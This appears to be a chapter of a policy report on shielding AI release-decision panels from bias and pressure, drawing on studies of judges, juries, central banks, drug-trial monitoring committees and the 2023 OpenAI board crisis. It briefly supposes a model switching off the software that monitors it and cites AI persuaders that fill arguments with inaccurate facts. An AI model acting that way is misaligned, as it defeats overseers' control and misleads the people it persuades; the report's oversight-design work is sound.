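In 2016 Kahan and other colleagues published an experiment on people whose job is to decide impartially. They recruited 253 American state judges, 225 lawyers, 250 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone ruled on two cases involving an ambiguously worded law. In each case, the researchers varied one detail that was legally irrelevant but likely to provoke people politically.

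In the first case, a group had left 400 large reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve on the Mexican border, and the question was whether this broke a rule against depositing junk or debris. Half the participants were told that the group were aid workers leaving water for people crossing illegally, and the other half that they were construction workers building a border fence. In the second case, a police officer leaked confidential information without knowing that this was a crime. The officer had warned a family-planning centre that a job applicant was hiding links to the other side of the abortion debate. Depending on the version, the centre was for or against abortion rights.

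Participants also answered four questions about their values. In the desert case, 77% of members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility found a violation by the aid workers, but only 41% found one by the construction workers. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52% found a violation by the aid workers and 74% found one by the construction workers.

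The next table shows how much a person's chance of finding a violation rose when that ruling suited their values, averaged across both cases.

| Group | Estimated effect of values (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

Judges of different outlooks mostly agreed, and the irrelevant detail did not divide them along political lines. The results were about twenty times as likely if judges had no bias as if they had a ten-point bias, but only about three times as likely as if they had a five-point bias. The study therefore does not rule out a small bias.

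The same people also rated the danger from social and environmental risks. The judges and lawyers split along the same lines as everyone else on risks such as global warming and legal marijuana. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training protects people from political bias only while they are doing legal work.

An AI release decision involves both kinds of task. Deciding whether agreed findings meet a written threshold is much like applying a statute. Estimating how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon is more like rating a risk, and the judges' training did not help with that. A panel could record a separate answer to each question, which would at least show where its members divide along political lines.

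Still, climate change is not part of a judge's job, so the risk ratings do not show that experts are biased about the risks they study. Kahan and colleagues thought their results gave some reason to trust climate scientists on the climate. They attributed the judges' resistance to a sense of which details matter, developed over many similar cases. AI evaluators have few past release decisions to learn from, so they may not have developed that sense yet.

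Other professionals have done worse than the judges. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians data comparing public and private services. The politicians misread the data more often when it contradicted their views, and giving them more evidence increased the influence of those views. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found a similar bias among staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry, although discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce it. An AI panel should therefore not assume that receiving more test results will make its judgments less biased.

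### How partisan AI safety has become

Party labels can influence overseers only if the parties are known to want different things. In 2025 the American public was about equally worried about AI across party lines, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats telling the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about its growing use. In a Gallup poll the same year, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. The parties differed more on trust in regulation, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats telling Pew that they trusted the US to regulate AI effectively.

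Politicians' views on AI regulation also cross party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation before release. Democratic governors signed the California and New York safety laws. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, despite objections from some Republicans. He nearly ordered government reviews in May 2026, but by September he was attacking calls for a slowdown.

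AI safety was therefore much less partisan than gun control or abortion, though the polls predate the 2026 election campaign, in which AI companies and their critics spent heavily. Cohen's results suggest that this could change quickly if party leaders took firm, opposing positions, because people rely on their party most when a policy is unfamiliar and open to interpretation, as many AI safety proposals are.

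Overseers can avoid worsening partisan reactions to their findings. A public tester who announces a finding next to a politician, or describes it in one party's slogans, gives the other party a reason to reject it. Even a neutral body will sometimes look biased to the losing side, as Kahan and colleagues pointed out about judges.

Inside an AI company, political party may matter less than the split between people who fear catastrophe and people who fear delay. These groups have their own heroes and insults, so a label such as "doomer" could work like a party label. No experiment in this section tested that directly. But Cohen's explanation is that people trust others who share their values to tell them what a proposal means, which would apply to both kinds of label.

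### Persuasion by AI

Unlike a party label, a language model can write a different argument for each reader and answer their objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100.

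The most persuasive combination of model training and instructions moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Tailoring the argument to the person's characteristics and views added less than one point. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

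Many of those facts were wrong. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Changes that made the models more persuasive generally made them less accurate.

Another well-known experiment seems to show a larger benefit from tailoring. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had a few details about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more with its side were 81% higher than in a debate with a human. Without those details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over humans. The plausible range for that increase was wide, from 26% to 161%, so the much larger British study is a better guide to what tailoring usually adds.

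A campaign could tailor its arguments to an AI company's board much more closely than the models did in either experiment. The participants were members of the public, and the models knew only basic facts about them. A board may have five members who have each published essays, given interviews and voted on earlier models, and a campaigner could use all of that. But a director who has the test results and a week to check a claim should be harder to persuade than a volunteer in a short online conversation.

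This sort of persuasion is difficult to classify as improper, because most simple tests for improper influence would not detect an invented statistic or a faked public comment. The practical defence is to check facts before members read them. Staff could require a source for every factual claim in a submission, and return submissions whose sources do not support their claims.

Overseers may also read AI-written summaries of the evidence, with no campaigner involved. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared nearly 5,000 AI summaries with the scientific texts they condensed. The AI summaries were almost five times as likely as human-written ones to draw overly broad conclusions. In a safety report, the same error could turn "no escape attempts in this test environment" into "no escape attempts".

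A developer's own model is a particularly poor choice for summarising evidence about that developer. If a panel needs AI summaries, it could get them from two models built by different companies and have a staff member check both against the original report. Panel members should still read the main findings themselves.

### Hidden sponsors, opposite framings and mixed panels

Cohen's students judged the programme on its content when they did not know which party supported it, so one remedy is to hide who sponsors a submission. Knowing the sponsor also affected doctors' judgement in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012), which asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted trials less if a drug company had paid for them, even when the trials were rigorous.

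Some distrust of sponsors is sensible, because a company can choose which results to publish. Hiding the sponsor's name permanently would deprive the panel of useful information about conflicts of interest. A better method is to hide the name until each member has rated the argument in writing. Members could change their ratings after seeing the name but would have to explain why. This would work for submissions from investors, campaigners and politicians, but not for the developer's own evidence, because nobody else could have supplied it.

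A second remedy is to give members the same facts in two opposite framings. One version of a brief might report that a safeguard stopped 970 of 1,000 attacks, and the other that 30 got through. *Political Preference Formation* (Druckman, 2004) found that framing often lost its effect when people also saw the opposing frame.

Evidence also supports asking people to imagine the opposite result. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students studies on whether the death penalty deters murder. Students told to be fair still favoured studies that agreed with them, but those asked whether they would have judged the same study equally good if it had reached the other conclusion did not. An AI panel could ask its members this about each important test. A member who dismisses an alarming result because the test was unrealistic should be willing to dismiss a reassuring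 result from the same test.

Opposite framings can make a weak case look as good as a strong one. Both versions of the brief should therefore use the same table of results, and staff should state how reliable each result is. If nine tests point to danger and one doesn't, readers of either version should be able to see that.

Some evidence also supports politically mixed panels. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had residents of two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss three political issues, including climate change, in like-minded groups. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative ones more conservative. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Cross and Tiller studied three-judge panels of the D.C. Circuit. Panels were more likely to follow a legal doctrine that went against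 the majority's politics when one judge came from the other party, perhaps because that judge could expose the majority for ignoring the doctrine.

American law already requires this kind of balance on some commissions. For example, no more than three of the FTC's five members may belong to the same party. Reserving seats by party on an AI panel could encourage members to act as party representatives on an issue that doesn't yet divide the parties clearly. A panel whose members already disagree about AI risk would probably only need to avoid drawing them all from one party.

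Having panel members write down their judgements before discussion would help to reveal how sponsors' names, as well as publicity, influence them. FDA advisory committees used to vote one member at a time, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. Since 2007 they have voted simultaneously. An AI panel could go further and collect its members' ratings while the sponsors' names are still hidden.

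The panel could then compare those ratings with the ones members give after learning the names. If support for an argument drops sharply when members learn that a rival company or an unpopular senator made it, the chair can ask what they learned about the evidence. Members will sometimes have a good answer, such as that source's history of misleading data. One changed rating proves little on a panel of only five, but the panel would have a record of such changes over many decisions.

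## Sequestration, quiet periods and controlled access to evidence

A panel that hides sponsors' names until its members have rated the arguments only delays their disclosure. Courts have gone much further with jury sequestration, which isolates jurors from outside contact and news until they reach a verdict. Few decision-makers are more fully protected from outside influence, but courts now seldom use sequestration.

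### How courts isolate juries

Sequestration began as a way to hurry jurors. Courts denied them food and water until they agreed, according to *Issues related to jury deliberations*, by the Canadian Steering Committee on Justice Efficiencies and Access to the Justice System. *Juror Delinquency in Criminal Trials in America, 1796-1996* (King, 1996) describes a South Carolina jury locked up without food or heat on a very cold night. Sympathetic citizens eventually passed them supper through a back window. Most American courts had stopped withholding food from jurors by the mid-nineteenth century. Courts now sequester jurors to keep outsiders from influencing the verdict.

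In full sequestration, jurors live in a hotel for the whole trial while court officers guard against contact with the media. Welty's *Jury Sequestration* also describes a partial form, in which jurors sleep at home but stay together, away from outsiders, during the trial day. A court can instead isolate jurors only while they deliberate, as Canadian law requires. Judges mostly consider sequestration when the press is discussing evidence they have excluded, such as a suppressed confession, or when someone may harass the jurors.

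The milder forms leave gaps. Jurors who sleep at home have their phones with them all evening. Isolating them only for deliberations may be too late, since New Zealand's Law Commission noted that someone who really wanted to influence the verdict might not wait until the end of the trial. Similarly, an investor who knows when an AI panel will stop taking calls can call before then.

Full isolation is expensive and unpleasant. Sequestering the jury in the Casey Anthony murder trial cost an estimated $360,000. Sequestering O.J. Simpson's jury cost nearly $3 million, and the jurors revolted over the restrictions. Court staff must decide whether spouses may visit, who pays for snacks and whether a juror who goes jogging needs an escort. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, recommends sequestration only for the most serious cases and as briefly as possible. Welty,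 a law professor in North Carolina, could not recall a single sequestered jury in the state.

### What New York learned

New York used to have the strictest jury sequestration rule in the country. It sequestered deliberating juries in all criminal cases, which cost about $4 million a year. In 1995 the legislature let judges send jurors home overnight during deliberations, except in trials for the most serious felonies, and required a report on the results.

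Lippman's *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials* reported savings of more than $1.85 million over the life of the trial legislation, including about $1.4 million from lower overtime for the officers who guarded jurors, $412,000 from hotels and $35,000 from meals. The increase in mistrials that opponents had predicted did not happen. Juries also became more representative, because people who could not spend nights away from home for family or religious reasons were now able to serve.

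The state ended mandatory sequestration altogether in 2001, after promising the court officers' union that its members would get overtime for other duties. Some of the rule's defenders therefore had a financial interest in it, and the same could happen with an expensive safeguard for AI panels.

The New York figures are good evidence about cost but poor evidence about fairness. The experiment excluded trials for the most serious crimes, which are probably the ones outsiders most want to influence. Mistrials are also a crude measure, because a juror who reads a newspaper at home and tells nobody doesn't cause one. Lippman's data do not show whether juries convicted more innocent people or acquitted more guilty ones after the change.

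The harm that sequestration does to verdicts is just as hard to measure. *Through the Eyes of the Juror*, a manual from the National Center for State Courts, lists sequestration as an extra source of stress in notorious trials. Jurors who resent their confinement may take it out on one side, or give in to the majority to get home sooner. New Zealand's Law Commission also worried that jurors would agree on a verdict to avoid another night together. The pressure would fall mostly on the lone dissenter, who on an AI panel might be the only member to notice a danger or a flaw in an alarming test.

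These fears are reasonable but hard to test, because nobody can run the same trial both with and without sequestration. Canada also forbids jurors to disclose their deliberations, which limits research there. In King's survey of 562 American trial judges, most judges in most cities said that misconduct affected few cases, but judges know only about the misconduct that comes to light. The best reason to think isolation would help is the French finding that the previous evening's crime news slightly lengthened juries' sentences.

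New Zealand now normally lets jurors go home after one day of deliberation. Judges in England have been allowed to send jurors home since 1994, and judges in six Australian states can also do so. In October 2000, a judge in the Bronx sent jurors home for the weekend although the defendants had refused to waive sequestration. The court's usual hotels were full during the World Series between the Yankees and the Mets, and the jurors would otherwise have spent three nights in distant lodgings with no chance to deliberate.

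### The Federal Reserve's quiet period

A quiet period restricts what decision-makers say to outsiders for a fixed time around a decision, but otherwise lets them live normally. The best-known example applies to the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Under the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy on External Communications of Committee Participants* (2026), the quiet period begins on the second Saturday before each regular meeting and ends at the close of the day after the meeting. *The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule* (Cloud Y, 2026) lists the quiet period for the meeting that ends on 9 December 2026 as 28 November to 10 December.

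During those 13 days, committee members do not give the public their views on the economy or monetary policy. Staff may still gather information from banks and markets and discuss the economy with the Treasury. The rule mainly limits what members say, so outsiders can still make demands. It would not stop a president from publicly calling for a rate cut on the morning of the vote.

The stated aims of the quiet period are effective deliberation and clear communication, but as a side effect it probably gives members some protection from lobbying. A member who has made no recent public prediction has less to defend at the meeting, and lobbyists cannot learn from interviews which members are wavering.

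The Federal Reserve also restricts trading. Employees who have the most sensitive information about a meeting should not place orders for shares or bonds during the same 13 days. Nobody with access to the committee's confidential information should bet on its decisions at any time. An AI panel would need similar rules, because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly and early knowledge of a release decision could be worth a lot of money.

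Quiet periods are easiest to run when everyone knows the date of the decision. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve's calendar of quiet periods disappeared from its website, around the time the bank announced that one of its 2027 meetings would discuss strategy without a vote on rates. Cloud Y asked whether that meeting would still need a quiet period. The written policy covers every regularly scheduled meeting, with no exception for one without a vote. AI release decisions have no fixed schedule, so a quiet period would have to start with an event, such as the developer handing over its final test results.

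### Data monitoring committees

A drug company that saw interim results from its own trial might be tempted to change how it ran the trial or analysed the data. An independent data monitoring committee therefore sees these results while the company does not, and it can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. Outside advisers to America's National Heart Institute proposed such committees in 1967 because people who had designed a trial could not be expected to judge its early results objectively.

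The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), describes how a meeting works:

1. In an open session, the committee can meet the sponsor, the researchers and sometimes FDA officials. They discuss matters that don't reveal which treatment is winning, such as recruitment and dropouts. The sponsor can also bring in relevant results from other trials.
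2. In a closed session, only the committee members and the statistician who prepared the figures compare the treatments.
3. The committee may then meet the sponsor again to give its recommendation, with as little of the interim data as the sponsor needs to act on it.

The FDA considers it unsafe to share a comparison of the treatments, even if they are labelled only A and B. If the committee wants no changes, its report can be a single sentence saying that the trial should continue as designed.

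Some committees also control what their own members see. *Avoiding routine gastric residual volume measurement in neonatal critical care*, the protocol for a trial involving newborn babies, includes results for each group of patients in the closed session. It leaves statistical estimates of the difference between the groups out of the report unless the committee asks for them. This may help keep members from fixating on one early number.

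The separation between a company and its trial's interim results sometimes fails. At a public FDA meeting in 2001, a speaker described a trial, from about ten years earlier, of HA-1A, an antibody for sepsis. The company's vice president for research and development had sat in the closed session and seen the interim results, which covered two-thirds of the data. Once an executive has seen such results, nobody can be sure they didn't influence the company's later decisions about the trial.

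An AI developer can't be kept from its own model's results in the same way, because its engineers run the model every day. But an outside evaluator could withhold the results of its own tests from the developer until the panel's members had recorded a first judgement. Until then, the developer could not retrain the model to pass those tests or prepare a campaign against a bad result. If a test revealed an immediate danger, the evaluator would have to tell the developer at once.

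Data monitoring committees have two limitations that matter for AI. First, they only make recommendations, and the sponsor makes the final decision, much as OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. Second, they need members who understand the research, and the FDA warns that too strict a definition of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable people, who have often worked with someone in the field. The FDA prefers to let the sponsor's experts talk to the committee under set restrictions.

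### Recording a judgement before seeing the context

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The Justice Department's inspector general found that circular reasoning had contributed to the mistake. Examiners who had seen Mayfield's print began to find its features in the blurred print from Madrid.

Linear sequential unmasking is meant to prevent bias by controlling the order in which an examiner sees evidence. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records what is there before seeing the suspect's print. Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Biased and Biasing* (2025) that the order matters even for information the examiner needs. The suspect's print is essential to the comparison, but it can still affect how the examiner reads the print from the crime scene.

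An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of evidence. Experts receive only material relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should examine the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting.

There is plenty of evidence that context biases experts. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) reports that fingerprint examiners often changed an earlier decision that two prints matched after hearing that someone else had wrongly matched them. It also cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

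Automated scores can have the same effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), volunteers compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a face looked more like the criminal's when told that the person had committed similar crimes, or that facial recognition software had given the face a high score. The researchers had assigned this information at random, and all the candidates were presumably innocent, but 57% of volunteers picked one as the criminal in the test with criminal histories, and 74% did in the test with software scores.

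AI evaluators often use another model to grade thousands of test conversations. Panel members should read a sample of the conversations before they see the grades. They should also read the log of a suspected escape attempt before they read the developer's explanation, which is relevant, but the developer has an interest in the result.

These experiments show that context causes bias, which is a good reason to delay showing it, but they did not test how much sequential unmasking helps. One drawback could be that people cling to a judgement once they have written it down. An AI safety panel could reduce this risk by asking members for a probability instead of a yes or no, keeping it private at first, and expecting them to revise it.

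Members should also wait to discuss the case until they have all the evidence. Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung tested this with mock juries in a civil case, as summarised in Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*. Some juries discussed the case briefly after hearing one side, while others waited until the end. The share that found for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between the two groups.

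The early discussion made jurors give more weight to evidence they heard afterwards, apparently because they felt they had already dealt with the rest. It did not commit them to the side they had heard first. The experiment used evenly balanced cases and a single discussion, so the effect might be smaller in a longer review with several discussions, but discussing the evidence early is still an easy mistake to avoid.

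### What each method keeps out

| Method | Outside contact | News | Irrelevant facts about the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequestration | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked if they come from outside the court |
| Partial sequestration | Blocked during the trial day | Available at home | Available at home |
| Federal Reserve quiet period | Members can listen but not give their views | Available | Available |
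| Data monitoring committee | Sponsor excluded from closed sessions | Available | Mostly available |
| Sequential unmasking | Allowed, except about the context | Available | Withheld |

Data monitoring committees keep the sponsor out of the room and also withhold information from the sponsor, an important feature that the table leaves out. Sequential unmasking also delays access to some relevant facts.

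An AI panel can be influenced by private contact, news coverage, and details in the evidence it reviews. An investor may call a member, a newspaper may publish a frightening leak, and a test report may mention that the launch is in three weeks. A ban on private contact deals with the call, and an editor can remove the launch date from the report. News is the hardest to block without sequestering members in a hotel, so the panel would have to rely on staff to check press claims.

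### A 14-day review

Suppose a five-member panel has 14 days to decide whether a new model exceeds a published limit on cyberattack skills. Two case officers control what reaches the members. One works for the panel and the other for an outside evaluator that the developer doesn't pay.

| Days | What members receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Raw test results and logs | Read alone, then record a first judgement on day 4 |
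| 5–7 | The developer's explanation, the evaluator's report and outside submissions | Send written questions and record any change of mind |
| 8–9 | Answers from the developer, the evaluator and a public advocate | Question them in an open session |
| 10–12 | Results of any checks and repeat tests | Read alone, then record a second judgement on day 12 |
| 13 | Nothing new | Discuss the case in a closed session |
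| 14 | Nothing new | Vote and sign written reasons |

For those two weeks, nobody may contact a member privately about the model, including the developer's executives, investors, officials and campaigners. Any attempt goes into the contact log. The case officers also remove the launch date, revenue forecasts and rivals' plans from the file, because none of these affects how well the model can attack a computer. Members may not comment publicly on the case or trade AI shares.

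Members still go home at night and keep their phones. They agree to avoid coverage of the model and to tell the case officers about anything they see by accident. Nobody can fully enforce this, but if a member reports a headline, the others can check it.

On day 4, the five members might estimate the chance that the model exceeds the limit at 10%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 60%. By day 12, the last member has lowered their estimate to 25%. When the panel meets on day 13, the chair shows everyone both sets of estimates and asks that member what changed, which nobody would have known to ask without the earlier figure. It would be a good answer that the evaluator repeated the worst test and found that the server had no password, but a bad one that the developer's team seemed very sure.

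The review takes 360 hours of expert time if each member works six hours a day on 12 of the 14 days. A panel that read everything at once and started talking on the first day might finish in ten days, so reading in stages would delay the release by about four days. A developer could avoid some of this delay by submitting the model while finishing other work, provided it did not change the model during the review.

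A 14-day review is far too slow for an emergency stop, which should happen first and be reviewed afterwards. It would be better suited to deciding on a restart. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days, so a 14-day review would have extended it by at least three days, or longer if the panel had waited for the company to finish its repairs.

### Late warnings

The 14-day review blocks private messages to panel members but gives anyone with new evidence a way to get it to the whole panel. This addresses a serious objection to isolation, that a panel might approve a model while an engineer is trying to reach it with bad news. The objection would be decisive if isolation meant blocking all messages.

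An engineer, a rival firm or a member of the public can send evidence to either case officer. If a message contains a checkable claim about the model's cyberattack skills, the officers must give it to all five members within a day. Either officer can pass a message on alone, but both must agree to withhold a message. This makes it harder for a developer or a campaign group to bury evidence by winning over one officer. After the vote, the members see everything the officers withheld.

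Drug trials have a weaker version of this. When the FDA knows of a safety problem in a related trial, it can ask the sponsor to confirm that the data monitoring committee has taken the problem into account, or to arrange a meeting with the committee. Both requests go through the sponsor, which may have a reason to play down the problem. An AI engineer should be able to contact the case officers without telling the developer.

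Some warnings contain no facts. If a safety researcher resigns on day 6 and posts only that they can no longer stay silent, the panel learns very little about the model. A case officer should ask the researcher what they saw and add any answer to the file. If there is no answer, the members don't need to hear about the resignation before they vote.

An urgent incident needs a faster procedure. Suppose that on day 10 the model, which the developer's staff already use, switches off the software that monitors it. The case officers tell all five members within an hour, and the 14-day clock stops. The developer can shut the model down immediately without asking the panel, just as a drug company can act at once to protect patients from an imminent hazard.

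The evaluator then has three days to examine the logs. Members read its findings alone and record a new judgement before the countdown to the vote resumes. Four days of the countdown remain, so the vote moves from day 14 to day 17.

A rival could abuse this procedure to delay the model by sending in a new alarm every few days. To prevent this, the clock should stop only if the evaluator finds some support for the claim, such as a matching log entry. A developer might also hold back a large batch of reassuring results until day 12, when nobody has time to check them. The panel should receive those results too, but the review should be extended by as long as the evaluator needs to check them.

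Reassuring evidence should get the same treatment as a warning. If the evaluator learns on day 11 that a programming error caused the model's worst score, the members need to know before they vote.

A warning may still not reach the panel in time, because an engineer may not know that the case officers exist or may be too frightened to write to them. Full isolation would make both problems worse, because the panel would also miss anything the engineer told a journalist.

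### Regulators and company boards

Sequestration is less practical for a regulator than for a jury because a regulator always has more cases. At the pace Lawfare noted, six models in three months, a single panel that spent 14 days on each would be in review for 84 of about 91 days. If its members had to live in a hotel during reviews, they would have roughly one week at home each quarter, and few qualified people would take the job.

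A regulator also has to stay in contact with the companies it regulates. When a developer reports a critical incident, someone at the agency has to read the report and perhaps call the company. Officials who lost contact with the industry for most of the year would be more vulnerable to informational capture.

The Federal Reserve's approach is more practical for such a body. The quiet periods around its eight regular meetings cover about 104 days a year, and the bank continues its other work throughout. An AI regulator could apply quiet periods slightly more narrowly, shielding only the people deciding a particular case. Their colleagues would keep meeting developers and reading incident reports, and would send anything relevant through the case officers.

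Full isolation would be even worse for a company's board. Directors are responsible for the whole business, including its finances and its response to a cyberattack, and they can't ignore these for two weeks. The executives would keep running the company in the meantime, and the directors would depend on them to learn what had happened, even though supervising executives is one of a board's main jobs.

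A board could instead assign the finding on risk to a separate panel whose members have no commercial duties. The directors would stay in touch with investors and staff, and receive the panel's finding with its reasons. They could still hold back a model for business reasons, but could not change the finding to suit a launch date.

Isolation also doesn't remove pressure that began before it. A panel member who heard in March that the company replaces people who delay launches will still remember it when sequestered in June.

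## Independence from those who can dismiss, fund or replace the overseers

An overseer who fears dismissal has a reason to please whoever can order it, even during a review in which nobody makes contact. Removal is one of four controls that determine how independent an overseer is:

- **Appointment:** who chooses the overseer, and for how long.
- **Removal:** who can dismiss or replace the overseer, and on what grounds.
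- **Budget:** who pays for the overseer's work and staff.
- **Information:** who decides what the overseer may see.

Any one of these controls is enough to apply pressure. A developer can stop a tester who has a job for life by withholding the model, and a testing body with full access can still lose half its staff in the next budget. These controls are most dangerous when held by someone who gains from a particular decision, so it matters whom an overseer is independent from. Britain's government testers depend on ministers, not developers, for their jobs and funding.

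Independence also protects overseers who are careless or biased. Removal protection is a compromise that allows dismissal only for stated causes, such as neglect or misconduct. It lets someone dismiss a bad overseer but requires them to give a reason that others can check.

### Evidence that tenure changes decisions

Trial judges in Pennsylvania serve ten-year terms, after which voters decide whether to keep them. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon examined 22,095 sentences for assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. They found that judges became harsher as their retention votes approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or roughly 30 to 45 days per case.

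Voters seldom remove a judge this way, so a small risk of dismissal seems to have been enough to affect sentencing. Huber and Gordon explain this by arguing that voters notice a sentence that looks too light more readily than one that looks too harsh. An AI overseer's incentives would depend on who decides whether to reappoint them. A politician who will be blamed for a disaster may prefer an overseer who delays too much, while an investor worried about lost time may prefer one who delays too little.

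The longest-running research on independence concerns central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7% and 9% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least. The countries with independent banks did not grow more slowly.

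Critics doubt that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that in some countries a powerful financial industry opposes inflation and lobbies for both low inflation and an independent central bank. If Posen is right, copying those countries' central bank laws without the political support behind them would achieve little. An AI agency with a good charter might likewise achieve little without supporters in government or industry.

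The written law can also be a poor guide to a central bank's actual independence. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor changed was a better predictor of inflation. High turnover may partly result from inflation, since governments replace governors after a crisis, but frequent departures of directors are still a useful warning sign at an AI agency.

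American law now protects officials less from dismissal than it once did. In 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the FTC, the competition regulator in the Pillsbury case, from dismissal without cause. In *Seila Law* (2020) it ruled that Congress could not give the same protection to the single director of a consumer finance agency. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect before it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*. It treated the Federal Reserve differently, letting Lisa Cook, a governor Trump had tried to dismiss, stay in office while her case continued.

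A model review takes days or weeks, so an AI testing official who was dismissed and won the job back in court a year later would have missed it. Anyone designing a federal AI agency should probably assume that a president can dismiss its leaders quickly, and rely more on the other three controls. Congress could, for example, give the agency several years' funding at once and a legal right to test models.

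### OpenAI's board, 17 to 21 November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had all the formal power they needed. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

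Some of what is known about the crisis comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit origins. Sutskever said in a deposition for the case that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever told him on a video call. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's retelling of a book by the journalist Karen Hao. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard just before the public did. Brockman lost the chairmanship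 and resigned.

On Saturday 18 November, investors began pressing for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety or security practices and described it as a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Shortly before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

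On Monday 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too.

**Tuesday 21 November.** The board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo stayed on, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats.

On one reading, this shows that a board's legal powers are of little use against the people who supply the money and do the work. Nobody outside the boardroom could overrule the directors, but Microsoft could offer the staff jobs, and the staff could leave the board in charge of a company with no employees. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The signatures of Murati and Sutskever are good evidence for this reading. Both had supplied complaints about Altman,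 so their signatures suggest fear of losing the company more than confidence in him.

On the other reading, the directors were to blame. They dismissed a popular leader without warning their largest investor and never gave the staff a convincing explanation. Sutskever himself testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. Employees are entitled to object when they hear that their company may collapse and are given no reason why it should. On this view, the pressure corrected a badly handled decision, and the board might have survived if it had published its evidence on the Friday.

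The episode can't show which reading is right, because the directors did not publish their evidence. It is also a weak test of whether a board can hold back a dangerous model, because the board's stated reason for the dismissal was a lack of candour and it had made no safety ruling. A law firm reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and reported in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

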